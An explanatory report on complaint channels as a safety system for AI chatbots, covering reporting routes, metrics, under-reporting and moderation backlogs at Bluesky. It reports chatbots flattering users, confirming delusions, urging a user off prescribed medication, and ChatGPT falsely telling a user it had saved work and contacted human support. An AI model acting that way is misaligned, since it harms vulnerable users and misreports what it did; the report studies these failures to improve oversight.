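# User complaint channels as a safety system for AI models, and how they fail under rapid growth

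## What a complaint channel is and what it is meant to catch

AI companies test their models before release and scan much of the traffic afterwards, but they learn of some failures only because somebody complains. A complaint channel is any way for a user, or anyone else the product has affected, to tell a company that its product did something wrong. The complaints that matter most for safety are about model misbehaviour, rather than wrong invoices or outages. Misbehaviour is anything a model does that its developer did not intend or that harms people.

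Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to stop a prescribed medicine all at once, and the chatbot praises the idea and gives no warning. A pharmacist has told the user that stopping suddenly is dangerous. The user can complain in six ways, which differ in how much of the conversation reaches the company and who reads the complaint.

- A rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer. Depending on the product, it carries the bare vote or the whole conversation. Companies usually read ratings in aggregate, and may train on them: Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, note that such votes were one input behind the 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering.
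- An in-app flag is a button that sends a particular output or conversation to the company with a stated reason. In ChatGPT, OpenAI has put it behind the thumbs-down, under "Select an issue" and then "Safety or Legal concern". Automated systems and a trained team review reports of problematic content, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.
- A support ticket is a written request for help that the company logs, assigns and closes. It carries the user's description and whatever the user pastes in. The first reader may well be software. OpenAI (2025) described a support operation with millions of requests a year, in which AI tools answer users and human staff pick out exchanges that should become test cases.
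- An abuse address is a mailbox for reports of harm. Anthropic's policy, in the copy on ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, gives a user-safety address for outputs that are "potentially inaccurate, biased or harmful". Here too the company gets a description, though presumably one that safety staff read.
- A public post reaches the company only if an employee comes across it or a journalist calls. At best it includes a screenshot.
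- A complaint to a regulator goes to an official outside the company, who decides what to pass on. xAI (2025) tells users of its chatbot Grok that they may turn to their local data protection authority if it handles a request about their personal data badly. That would be an awkward fit for bad medical advice.

Quick routes tend to deliver the conversation without the user's explanation, and written ones tend to do the reverse, but both pieces matter. A transcript in which a chatbot applauds a decision looks pleasant, and only the user's remark about the pharmacist shows what is wrong with it. In the study behind *WeAudit* (2025), 45 participants filed 164 structured reports on generative AI. One question was why the user found the output harmful, and to whom, and several of the practitioners who read the reports singled out the answers as useful.

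### From the user to the repair

A complaint that leads to a repair passes through six steps. First, the user has to notice the problem, which is easy when the answer is gibberish but hard when it is false and stated confidently. Second, the user has to report it, and many people stop there because they cannot find the button or doubt that anyone will read what they send. Third, staff or software triage the reports, sorting them by urgency and sending each to the people who can act on it.

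The fourth step is grouping the report with similar ones. One complaint about medicines may be a fluke, whereas forty in the week after an update suggest a regression, meaning that the update made the product worse. Engineers then diagnose the problem by trying to reproduce the behaviour and find its cause. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff of AI developers. The developers wanted to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location. Most of the systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to a free-text field.

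The last step is to fix the problem and reply to the person who complained. The company may retrain the model, change its standing instructions, add a filter or restore an earlier version, but it often does not reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, submitted 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's form for European users, using the account of an invented 13-year-old. It got no response to 19 of them, according to its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. A company may act on a report without replying, but the person who complained has no way to know.

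Losses compound along this path. If half of the cases that reached each of the first five steps went on to the next, about 3 in 100 would get as far as a repair.

### Three classes of complaint in one inbox

The complaint about the medicine concerns the model's behavior. The same inbox also receives complaints about people who use the model to harm someone else, for instance by making a fake nude image of a classmate, and about ordinary product faults, such as a double charge or a lost chat history. A company will deal with most of these complaints badly if it treats them all the same way.

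To investigate model misbehaviour, engineers need the conversation but have little need for the user's identity. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company unlinks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the user's ID before it uses the feedback. This protects the user, but whoever studies the rating probably cannot ask the user a follow-up question.

When a complaint concerns misuse, the company needs to know who is involved, because it has to take the content down, act against an account and sometimes inform the authorities. When OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, it may include information about the user responsible and about the victim. The person complaining may not have an account. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) sets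 out a removal process for anyone affected by such images, including synthetic ones, and OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* confirms that people can report a shared conversation without signing in. Evidence also needs careful handling, because even possessing child abuse images may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give any guidance on this.

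Product faults are numerous and mostly have known remedies, so a company can automate much of the work of handling them. OpenAI's support tools, for example, already deal with refunds and invoices. The risk is that a report of dangerous behaviour lands in the same queue. An earlier version of xAI's acceptable use policy gave the same email address for reporting violations that the company's FAQ gives for subscription questions.

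Some events involve both misuse by a person and misbehavior by the model, as when someone requests a fake nude and the model produces it. If a clerk can file such a report under only one category, either the safeguard will go unrepaired or the image will stay online. The reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built avoids this by asking separate yes-or-no questions about whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intent could exploit the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the ordinary submission and shows guidance on the proper authorities.

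### Why testing does not make reports unnecessary

A company can look for misbehaviour itself, as Microsoft (2026) describes for the consumer version of its assistant Copilot. Testers try to provoke harmful output, a practice known as red teaming. The company then builds automated evaluations for the risks it has identified and adds to them as new issues come up. But nobody writes a test for a failure, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to suddenly stop a course of medicine, until someone has imagined or encountered it.

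Before chatbots were common, *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) had already argued that formal audits miss some critical problems that surface only in everyday use, and that users can find these problems without understanding the algorithm. Some companies had reached the same conclusion. Four of the practitioners interviewed for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) had built reporting features into their own products, including a plug-in for reporting harmful outputs of an image recognition service. Formal audits miss even more in general-purpose models because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, people use them in settings that the developers never contemplated.

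Proactive detection finds some problems through automated scanning or testing, without waiting for a user to report them. OpenAI runs automated tools over prompts, answers and uploads to find content that may be harmful or break its rules. But whoever sets up a scan has to specify what it should find, and a harmful answer about a medicine can be warm and fluent and look much like thousands of harmless ones. Better classifiers will catch more of these answers, but they will not reveal what the pharmacist said or that the user ended up in hospital.

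### Measuring a channel

An invented example shows how the usual measures work. In one week, a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines to 1,000 users, and 20 of them report it. Another 60 users report medical answers that were correct but unwelcome.

The reporting rate, the share of people encountering a problem who report it, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Precision, the share of reports that describe a real problem, is 20 in 80, or 25%. Recall is the share of real problems that somebody reports, so it depends on what counts as one problem. If every bad answer counts separately, recall is also 2%. But if all 1,000 bad answers come from a single fault in the model and that fault counts as one problem, recall is 100%, because at least one person has reported it.

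A complaint channel can work even when few people use it, because only one affected user needs to report a fault, but it is likely to miss faults that affect few people. If each affected user reports independently with probability *r*, the chance that at least one of *n* affected users reports the fault is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. At a reporting rate of 2%, a fault that affects 1,000 people is almost certain to be reported, while one that affects 10 people has about an 18% chance. The chance is no higher for a serious fault unless people are more likely to report serious faults.

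If the staff read 50 reports a week while 80 arrive, the backlog of unhandled reports grows by 30 a week and reaches 120 after four weeks. About 30 of those 120 describe dangerous advice, unless triage has moved the real cases to the front of the queue. Suppose an automated scan also picks out 400 conversations in the first week, and 300 of them contain the dangerous advice. Its precision is 75% and its recall, counted by answers, is 30%.

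The company can work out precision by reading its 80 reports. To work out the reporting rate or recall, it would have to check a sample of conversations that drew no complaint, because the figure of 1,000 does not appear in the inbox. Published numbers are easy to misread for this reason. The social network Bluesky (2024) announced that 5.6% of its active users had filed at least one report in 2023. This is not a reporting rate, since nobody knows how many of the other users encountered something worth reporting. Bluesky did publish enough to calculate the precision of one form of proactive detection, though the count is tiny. Its systems flagged four possible instances of child sexual abuse material, of which two were false alarms.

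### What the main chatbots offer today

Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no feedback mechanism. Since they picked mostly well-known products, many from large companies, the rest of the market is probably worse.

Products with a thumbs-down button differ in what it sends to the company. In the Microsoft 365 version of Copilot, Microsoft receives only the vote until the user presses Submit, which adds the prompt and the response; chat history, files and logs need the user's permission. After a thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, the company also attaches the conversation, has trained reviewers look at feedback and keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. The user with the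 medicine could therefore send one company the full conversation and another only a negative vote.

Users can lose some privacy when they complain. By default, Anthropic does not train models on its business customers' conversations, but it may train on conversations those customers send as feedback. xAI likewise warns Grok users who have opted out of training that it may still train on any feedback they volunteer. Frik and colleagues found that most of the products they examined did not explain what happens to feedback, who sees it or what data is sent with it.

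The products also differ in where they send someone with a serious concern. Gemini has a "Bad response" button with an "Offensive / Unsafe" reason, a general "Report a problem" form in the help menu and a separate "Report legal issue" option. Grok has a flag icon for offensive or inaccurate content, but reports about Grok answers on the social network X go through X's own reporting tools, according to the Australian online safety regulator eSafety. Meta has a form for reporting a source that Meta AI used in an answer. The French company Mistral AI has a process better suited to a lawyer than to a worried patient. Its *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* asks for a link to the conversation, a description, an argument that the content is illegal or breaks the company's rules, a country and, except in cases of child abuse material, a name and email address.

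ChatGPT puts its safety report behind the thumbs-down, where users with a serious complaint may not look for it. Frik and colleagues observed the same weakness in a prototype they tested with 13 eBay users. They gave some participants scenarios involving serious harm, and several of these skipped the thumbs and looked for another way to report, especially if they thought the thumbs were only a vote. A flag right beside the thumbs confused some participants. The sample is small and the setting was online shopping, but the researchers' advice to keep the thumbs and add a separate "Report a problem" option in the menu seems sensible for any chatbot.

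Outside experts who find that a model's safeguards fail often end up reporting it through the same feedback button that users press to complain about a dull poem. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google pays security researchers up to $20,000 for attacks such as one that alters a victim's account, but excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and alignment issues from the programme. Google wants those reported through in-product feedback, with details of the model and the context.

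Some users can't submit feedback with the built-in buttons, or can submit only a rating. Employers can switch off Copilot feedback for their staff, and if they leave it on, the IT administrator can read what employees submit and see their names. Administrators can also turn off the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on Anthropic's developer console, according to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Claude Console*. Google lets school accounts rate a Gemini answer but not add a comment, so pupils can't use the rating button to explain what was wrong with an answer.

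## Who reports, and which failures go unreported

How many reports a company should expect about a particular failure in a given week depends on four factors:

expected reports = users × share affected × share of those who recognise the problem × share of those who then report it

The reporting rate is the product of the last two factors. It helps to keep them apart because they call for different remedies. A better report button helps only people who already know that something is wrong.

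A hypothetical chatbot with 100 million weekly users has two faults. It refuses harmless requests, and it agrees with users who are losing touch with reality.

| | Refuses harmless requests | Confirms delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Share affected | 2% | 0.001% |
| People affected | 2,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who recognise the problem | 90% | 10% |
| Share of those who report it | 1% | 5% |
| Expected reports | 18,000 | 5 |

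The company gets 3,600 complaints about refusals for every complaint about delusions, even though delusions are more serious and people who recognise them are five times as willing to report them. Most of the gap exists because refusals affect 2,000 times as many people, but users are also less likely to recognise delusions. If a better form doubled users' willingness to report delusions, the company would get 10 reports rather than 5. If instead half of the affected users recognised what was happening, it would get 25.

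It is hard to use the formula to work out how many people a fault affected from the number of reports. Five reports might come from 1,000 people with a reporting rate of 0.5%, or from 50 people with a rate of 10%. The formula also gives only an average. A widely shared post about a fault can make users more likely to recognize it and more willing to report it overnight, so a surge in complaints doesn't necessarily mean the fault has become more common.

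### Measured reporting rates

Developers at Google rarely used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in Cider Chat, an AI assistant built into their programming environment. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of its logs, in which 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations containing some 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 of those turns, or 0.6%, and 2% of the conversations included a rating.

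These are not reporting rates, because most of the answers presumably gave no cause for complaint. The same logs allow a closer estimate. Software classified about 8% of turns, or nearly 2,900, as expressing pleasure or displeasure, based on the developers' follow-up messages. Only 32 of those turns, roughly 1 in 90, also had a thumbs rating. This is a rough guide at best, because the software makes mistakes and Google's developers are hardly typical users.

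Medicine has better figures because researchers can count the cases themselves. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected studies that had searched intensively for side effects and found that most of the cases had not reached the official reporting system. A later review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, reports that they found under-reporting of up to 94%.

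Even serious drug reactions often go unreported. In five hospital studies of more serious reactions, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 95% went unreported. The median was lower, at 85%, in 19 studies that each looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug. In Canada, the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years. Reporting rates are much higher in some places, such as one Australian centre where staff had reported about 72% of severe skin reactions.

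These percentages don't transfer directly to chatbots. Many of the people who failed to report were doctors, who would have had to fill in a form about somebody else's illness, whereas a chatbot user only has to press a button. On the other hand, doctors are trained to recognise side effects. Severity alone probably doesn't produce reports about chatbots either.

Patients can report side effects too, but often don't. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon et al., 2023) reviewed 13 studies of the reasons. The most common, found in 10 of the studies, was ignorance: patients did not recognise the reaction, did not know that they could report it or did not know what a report required. Six studies found complacency, mostly a belief that only safe drugs reach the market and that the serious side effects are already known. Six found lethargy,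 the review's term for patients saying that reporting took too long or that they would do it if the process were easier. The share of patients giving ignorance as a reason ranged from 11% to 73%, while the share citing effort never exceeded about 17%, which suggests that shortening the form would solve only a small part of the problem.

In three of the review's studies, better-educated patients were more likely to report, and single studies found the same for people with higher incomes and people in cities. If chatbot users behave similarly, a company will hear less about failures that mostly affect poorer or less educated people. This may matter more as a product spreads. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an OpenAI statement that by May 2025 ChatGPT adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

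### Users who see nothing wrong

Some users like faulty answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's model Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used automated classifiers to find conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let the model make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

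The researchers also looked at the smaller number of cases where harm seemed to have occurred. When users had sent a message Claude had scripted, or otherwise acted on its directions, and there were signs of harm, the approval rate was well below average. These users often expressed regret. When users had come to believe something false, the approval rate was above average. In about 50 cases, people had adopted conspiracy theories or similar beliefs with Claude's encouragement, and some had lost money, ended relationships or got into legal trouble. Most of them kept their beliefs. Users seem to give a thumbs-down when they regret what happened, so those who still hold a false belief have no reason to give one.

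This evidence is weakened by the fact that people who rate conversations are self-selected, the classifiers make errors, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical answer. An experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) avoids some of these problems. Participants rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality than answers without flattery, whether they judged a hypothetical situation or talked to the model live.

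People who want something harmful from a model are also unlikely to complain when they get it. If a model helps someone harass a colleague, the satisfied user is the only person who has seen the failure. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that, in two public collections of chatbot conversations, the user messages associated with positive feedback were more toxic than a random sample. The difference was small, and toxic wording is only a crude sign of bad intent.

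Other users are too unwell to recognise the harm. Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* published a few such cases from complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, obtained through a public records request. Gizmodo could not verify the complaints because the agency had removed the names. A user in Virginia described several weeks in which ChatGPT told stories of murder investigations, surveillance and assassination plots. When the user asked whether these were real, ChatGPT either said yes or gave poetic replies that sounded like confirmation. A user in Washington state asked for reassurance about what was real, and by the user's account ChatGPT gave it across 71 exchanges, then took it back. Both users tried to check what was real, but they asked only ChatGPT, which was misleading them.

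Users who recover can report what happened, though by then the fault may have affected many others. A user in Florida complained after "eventually" realising that what had felt like spiritual mentorship was synthetic. Others write while they are still confused. A complainant in North Carolina accused OpenAI of stealing a "soulprint" and using it to update the model. The Washington complaint is worded as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that a chatbot wrote some of it. A reader could easily dismiss such complaints as nonsense, but the writer's state of mind may be the most important evidence in them.

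Sharma and colleagues also point out that trends in voluntary feedback are hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with the potential for these harms rose during the period they studied, most sharply around June 2025. The model might have become worse, or users might have become more willing to confide in it. Models may also have improved, leaving people with fewer basic errors to complain about, so that troubling conversations made up a larger share of the remaining feedback. In the invented example, halving the number of needless refusals would double delusions' share of complaints even if no more people were harmed.

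### Outsiders and people who cannot find the form

The intake formula counts only users, but relatives and friends are often better able to see that something has gone wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that in some cases of psychosis, family members mentioned that the patient had used AI to develop a deeply held theory before the break with reality. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* begins with a man who offered to look at a friend's programming project and found that none of the code made sense.

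Suppose each of the 1,000 people with delusions in the invented example has one close relative. If 30% of these relatives notice the problem and 5% of those report it, the company will get 15 more reports, three times as many as the users themselves submit. So for rare and serious harms, a report form that doesn't require an account could help more than any improvement to the buttons inside the product.

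Relatives usually can't supply the conversation, however. One of the FTC complaints came from a mother in Utah who knew roughly what ChatGPT had been telling her son during a delusional breakdown: that he should not take his prescribed medication and that his parents were dangerous. She could have described this to OpenAI, but she told the agency she couldn't find a contact number for the company.

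Other outsiders never find out that there is anything to report. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side of the story, and users ended relationships on that basis. The partners might have objected to these answers, but they never saw them.

Even a customer with an account may fail to reach anyone. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* quotes a complaint from a subscriber to Claude's $100-a-month plan, who said that Anthropic's support had not answered repeated attempts to contact it. Another complaint, in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), comes from someone who had accidentally deleted a ChatGPT account. OpenAI said that it could not recover the data. The customer sent a second, more detailed request with receipts, got what the complaint calls a generic denial, and went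 to the FTC with allegations about how OpenAI retains data.

According to a complaint from a user in Pennsylvania, the user spent hours working with ChatGPT on writing about an illness and asked it to save the work. ChatGPT repeatedly said that it had saved everything, had escalated the matter to human support and was contacting the staff every hour. The user believed that help was on its way, but ChatGPT later admitted that it had contacted nobody. This is a particularly bad way to lose a report, because people who might otherwise keep looking for a complaint form have every reason to stop once they think the company already knows.

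Even after people find the form, some give up at each step. If a form has five screens and a fifth of the remaining people quit at each, only about a third of those who start will finish. Those who finish are likely to be the angriest or most organised, not necessarily the most harmed. Designers can't remove every question, because engineers need some of the answers and a little effort deters idle complaints. It makes more sense to accept a report after one short description and ask for the other details afterwards.

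Some patients in the studies that Costa and colleagues reviewed were reluctant to report side effects because the authorities had given no feedback, or taken no action, on previous reports. A chatbot company that leaves 19 out of 20 reports unanswered, as OpenAI did in the test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, may also discourage people from reporting again.

### The FTC complaints and the 0.07% estimate

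Gizmodo asked the FTC for a year's worth of complaints about ChatGPT and reported in August 2025 that there were 93, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Many were about problems such as subscriptions that were hard to cancel and fake ChatGPT websites. One person said ChatGPT's advice on feeding a puppy had made the dog sick, and another said its instructions for cleaning a washing machine had caused skin burns. A small number alleged serious psychological harm.

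FedScoop's separate request turned up about 200 complaints, but these concerned several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Some people who complained about xAI had confused it with cryptocurrency services. The FTC does not respond to each complaint, but a spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency uses them to direct its investigations and inform consumers about fraud trends.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, gives a much larger figure. It estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculated that this is about 560,000 people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

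Dividing the number of complaints by the 560,000 would not give a reporting rate. OpenAI estimated how many people show symptoms, while the FTC complaints come from people who blame the product. Someone may be manic for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT may have responded well. The estimate also covers users worldwide in a single week, whereas the complaints come from the United States over about a year. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may show signs for many weeks. The FTC is also an unusual place to complain about a chatbot, and OpenAI's own support queue presumably contains many more such cases.

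The estimate is uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the result when cases are so rare, and that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users shows signs of psychosis or mania, and a detection system finds all of them but also wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 of the rest. The estimate would then be almost exactly 0.07%, but about six out of seven people flagged would show no such signs. The system could also undercount by missing people whose messages look ordinary.

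Companies also choose what to publish. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI until late 2024, as arguing that AI companies are more inclined to release analyses that reflect well on them. OpenAI's announcement presents the estimate alongside a claimed reduction of 65% to 80% in unsatisfactory responses. Outsiders therefore have reason to want access to the method, though a company trying to look good would not invent such a large and embarrassing figure.

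Even with these caveats, the estimate shows why a small number of complaints is poor evidence that a harm is rare. If ChatGPT made matters worse for 1 in 1,000 of the people in OpenAI's estimate, that would be 560 people in one week. The FTC received fewer than 100 complaints about ChatGPT, on all subjects, in a year.

### Complaints inferred from conversation

When users don't press a feedback button, a company can still look for complaints in what they type. At the 2026 Observe conference, Stuart Sy of OpenAI described how the company does this. According to Arize, the software company that hosted the conference, Sy asked the audience who had used ChatGPT, then who had rated a response, who had filed a bug report, and who had contacted support. Fewer hands went up each time. ZenML's *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026), another summary of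 the talk, reports that people tended to give OpenAI feedback when an experience was very good or very bad, and that most of the problems in between went unreported.

However, users often correct the model in their next message, for example by explaining why an answer is wrong and asking ChatGPT to try again. Such a message is effectively a complaint, and it may contain a better diagnosis than the user would have bothered to write on a form. OpenAI uses a language model to read conversations and turn these corrections into structured feedback. According to Sy, this increased the volume of usable feedback by two to three times. It can help reveal faults such as "Goblin Mode", OpenAI's name for one ChatGPT personality's habit of bringing up goblins and trolls where they did not belong.

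The Google study suggests that the gain could be larger. Nam and colleagues had a model classify the sentiment of each message that followed an answer from the assistant. They first removed pasted error logs, which the model tended to misclassify as anger. This gave a positive or negative signal on about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as thumbs ratings did. The two multiples aren't directly comparable, because Google compared inferred sentiment with thumbs alone, while OpenAI was adding to a pool that already included support tickets, social media posts and other sources.

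Negative signals are easier to find than positive ones. In the Google logs they were about seven times as common, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* likewise found that later messages in a conversation often contain negative feedback but rarely praise. When two of the Google researchers checked a sample by hand, the software's label was right for 85% of the negative messages. That is accurate enough to choose conversations for a person to read, but it doesn't establish that the model was at fault, since people also get annoyed by correct answers they don't understand.

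OpenAI applies its method only to users who have agreed to let the company train on their conversations. This is a reasonable limit on reading private chats, but it excludes users who opt out, and people with sensitive problems may be especially likely to do so.

Inferring complaints from conversation mostly raises the last factor in the intake formula, the share of people who report a problem once they have recognised it. The method works well for goblins, because anyone can see that a goblin doesn't belong in a tax question. It helps much less when a chatbot is confirming a person's delusion. Users whom Sharma and colleagues describe as having adopted false beliefs typically sent Claude messages such as "you've opened my eyes" and "this makes so much sense". Software looking for dissatisfied customers would probably count those as praise.

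## How reports and backlogs grow with the number of users

A complaint that reaches the right inbox still does no good if nobody reads it in time. How long it waits depends on the arrival rate, which is the number of reports that come in per day, and the handling rate, which is the number that staff can decide per day. The backlog grows while arrivals exceed the handling rate. Because reports come in bursts, waits become long well before the average arrival rate reaches the handling rate.

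Take a reviewer who needs 90 seconds for an average report and can therefore decide 40 an hour. If a new report arrived exactly every 90 seconds, none would wait. In practice six may arrive together after ten quiet minutes, and the reviewer can't use the quiet minutes to get ahead. The simplest model in queueing theory assumes that reports arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. In that model,

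average time from arrival to decision = handling time ÷ (1 − load)

where load is the arrival rate divided by the handling rate.

| Load | Reports arriving per hour | Average time to a decision | Average number of open reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 3 minutes | 1 |
| 80% | 32 | 7.5 minutes | 4 |
| 90% | 36 | 15 minutes | 9 |
| 95% | 38 | 30 minutes | 19 |
| 99% | 39.6 | 2.5 hours | 99 |

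Going from 50% to 80% load adds 12 reports an hour and delays each one by less than five minutes, while going from 95% to 99% adds fewer than two reports an hour but delays each one by two hours. A large team that shares one queue can run closer to full load before the waits become serious, because someone is always about to finish a report, but its waits also rise steeply as it gets closer still.

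The last column follows from Little's law, which holds for any queue that is stable over the long run:

backlog = arrival rate × average wait

At 95% load, 38 reports an hour times half an hour gives 19 open reports. Any two of the quantities in the law determine the third. A company that receives 50,000 reports a day and decides them in 40 minutes on average has about 1,400 open at a time. If it has 100,000 open at the same arrival rate, the average wait is two days. Moving urgent reports to the front makes the others wait longer and doesn't change the average unless the urgent ones are quicker to decide.

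### Staffing for 50,000 reports a day

At 90 seconds each, 50,000 reports take 1,250 hours of work. That is an eight-hour shift for about 156 reviewers, and if each works five days out of seven, the company needs to employ about 220. This assumes that reviewers lose no time to illness, training or slow-loading pages. It also puts the team at 100% load, where the formula gives no finite wait. Bringing the load down to 90% takes about 243 people.

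Suppose the company has its 220 reviewers and arrivals double for a week. The team falls behind by 50,000 reports a day and ends the week with 350,000 open, so a new report at the back of the queue will wait seven days. Arrivals then drop to 45,000 a day, and the team can review only 5,000 old reports a day on top of the new ones. Clearing the backlog will take ten weeks.

Hiring helps only after a delay, because the company has to recruit and train new reviewers, often by taking experienced ones off the queue. A company that waits for a backlog before it hires will therefore have its worst delays while many of its users are new. It can protect against this by keeping more reviewers than it usually needs, although the extra capacity looks wasteful in a normal week.

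### Bluesky from 2023 to 2025

Bluesky's growth is a good test of this arithmetic because the company published yearly totals both before and after it became large. According to Bluesky, in 2023 people reviewed every report, none were resolved automatically, and the company hired its moderators directly instead of using a contractor. In 2024 the number of users grew ninefold, according to *Bluesky 2024 Moderation Report* by Aaron Rodericks, the company's head of trust and safety (Rodericks, 2025). The 2025 figures come from Bluesky (2026), and the ratios below are calculated from the published totals.

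| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at the end of the year | 2.89 million | 25.94 million | 41.41 million |
| Reports | 358,000 | 6.48 million | 9.97 million |
| Reports per user | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average reports per day | 980 | 17,700 | 27,300 |
| Users who filed a report | 77,000 | 1.19 million | 1.24 million |
| Share of all users | 2.7% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Reports per person reporting | 4.7 | 5.4 | 8.0 |

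The number of reports per user doubled during the surge and then levelled off. If Bluesky had hired moderators in proportion to its users in 2024, it would have had about half as many as it needed to handle reports at the same pace. Most of the doubling came from a larger share of users filing reports. Bluesky's 5.6% figure for 2023 covers only active users, so it isn't directly comparable with the later percentages. In 2025 the number of people reporting hardly changed, but each of them filed about 50% more reports.

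The ratio for 2025 is flat partly because of how users are counted. Millions of people joined near the end of 2024 and had only weeks to report anything that year. Dividing each year's reports by the average of the opening and closing user counts, and assuming no users at the start of 2023, gives about 0.25 for 2023, 0.45 for 2024 and 0.30 for 2025. Reports per user nearly doubled during the 2024 surge and then fell by a third. Both calculations put the peak in the year of fastest growth, when a moderation team is least ready for it.

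Until late August 2024, Bluesky's moderators handled most reports within 40 minutes. Then many new users joined from Brazil, reports spiked to as many as 50,000 a day, and the company had its first backlog of the year. According to Rodericks, Bluesky enlarged its Portuguese-language team, built automated tools for high-risk areas such as child safety, and hired moderators through an outside vendor for the first time. A few months earlier, it had taken pride in not using outside vendors for moderation.

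A larger wave followed the American election in November. Xataka On's *Bluesky Faces Its First Big Challenge Following X’s User Exodus* quotes a post from Bluesky's safety team announcing 42,000 reports in 24 hours, with about 3,000 more arriving each hour. The team called this a record, but Rodericks later cited spikes of 50,000 in August, so the company may have counted the two differently. The team said it was triaging the queue to quickly remove the most harmful content, such as child sexual abuse material.

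Later that month Euronews (2024) reported that Bluesky would quadruple its moderation team, and by the end of the year the team numbered roughly 100. The company had only 20 full-time staff in December, according to Prospect's *Bluesky* (2024), so most of the moderators presumably worked for contractors. At 90 seconds a report and five shifts a week, 100 people could decide about 23,000 reports a day. That would have covered the average day in 2024, but not the November peak or the average day in 2025. This estimate is rough, because Bluesky may need more or less than 90 seconds and its moderators have other work, such as appeals, but it may help explain why a fourfold increase did not end the delays.

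Some of the extra load came from people the network hadn't attracted when it was small. According to ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains — and bots*, Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech looked at the 100 most followed named people on Bluesky in late November and found that 44% had at least one duplicate account posing as them. Professional copyright firms began to search the network after the Brazilian influx. Bluesky had confirmed four copyright cases in the first half of 2024, but there were 160 in September alone. Its reports of child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house rose from two in 2023 to 1,154 in 2024 and 5,238 in 2025. These reports grew much faster than the number of users, which rose fourteenfold over the same period, though better detection must explain part of the increase.

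The most dangerous content was still a tiny share of what users reported. In 2025, they filed about 5,500 reports about self-harm, an average of 15 a day among some 27,000 other daily reports. If moderators had handled reports in order of arrival, those 15 would have waited as long as the spam reports. At first, the categories users chose did little to help moderators find urgent cases. In 2024, users filed 933,000 reports, about one in seven, under "Illegal or Urgent Issues", but Bluesky later said that category had captured many unrelated complaints.

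### Faster decisions, and what they did to the queue

In December 2024 Bluesky began using software on reports of impersonation. In high-confidence cases, this cut processing time to seconds. Some of the accounts had done nothing wrong, and Rodericks says people reviewed the false positives and all appeals, so the automation created some review work even as it reduced the work of handling reports.

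Bluesky's software puts labels such as "nudity" on images, and its mistakes can quickly add to moderators' work. The company judged this system 99.9% accurate in June 2024. In November, users posted about 38.6 million images and videos. If the software got one in a thousand wrong, it made nearly 39,000 mistakes that month. Human moderators review every appeal against a label, and by the end of the year backlogs were delaying these reviews. In 2024, 93,000 users filed 205,000 appeals of all kinds.

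A backlog can also create more reports, because other people keep seeing a post while it waits for review, and some of them report it too. If a scam post draws one report every two hours, moderators who decide within 40 minutes will usually handle one report, but those who take two days will handle about 25. Bluesky entered 2025 with what it called "significant review backlogs" and thinks users reported some of the waiting content several times, which would have inflated its totals. Repeat reports did not make Bluesky review a post any sooner.

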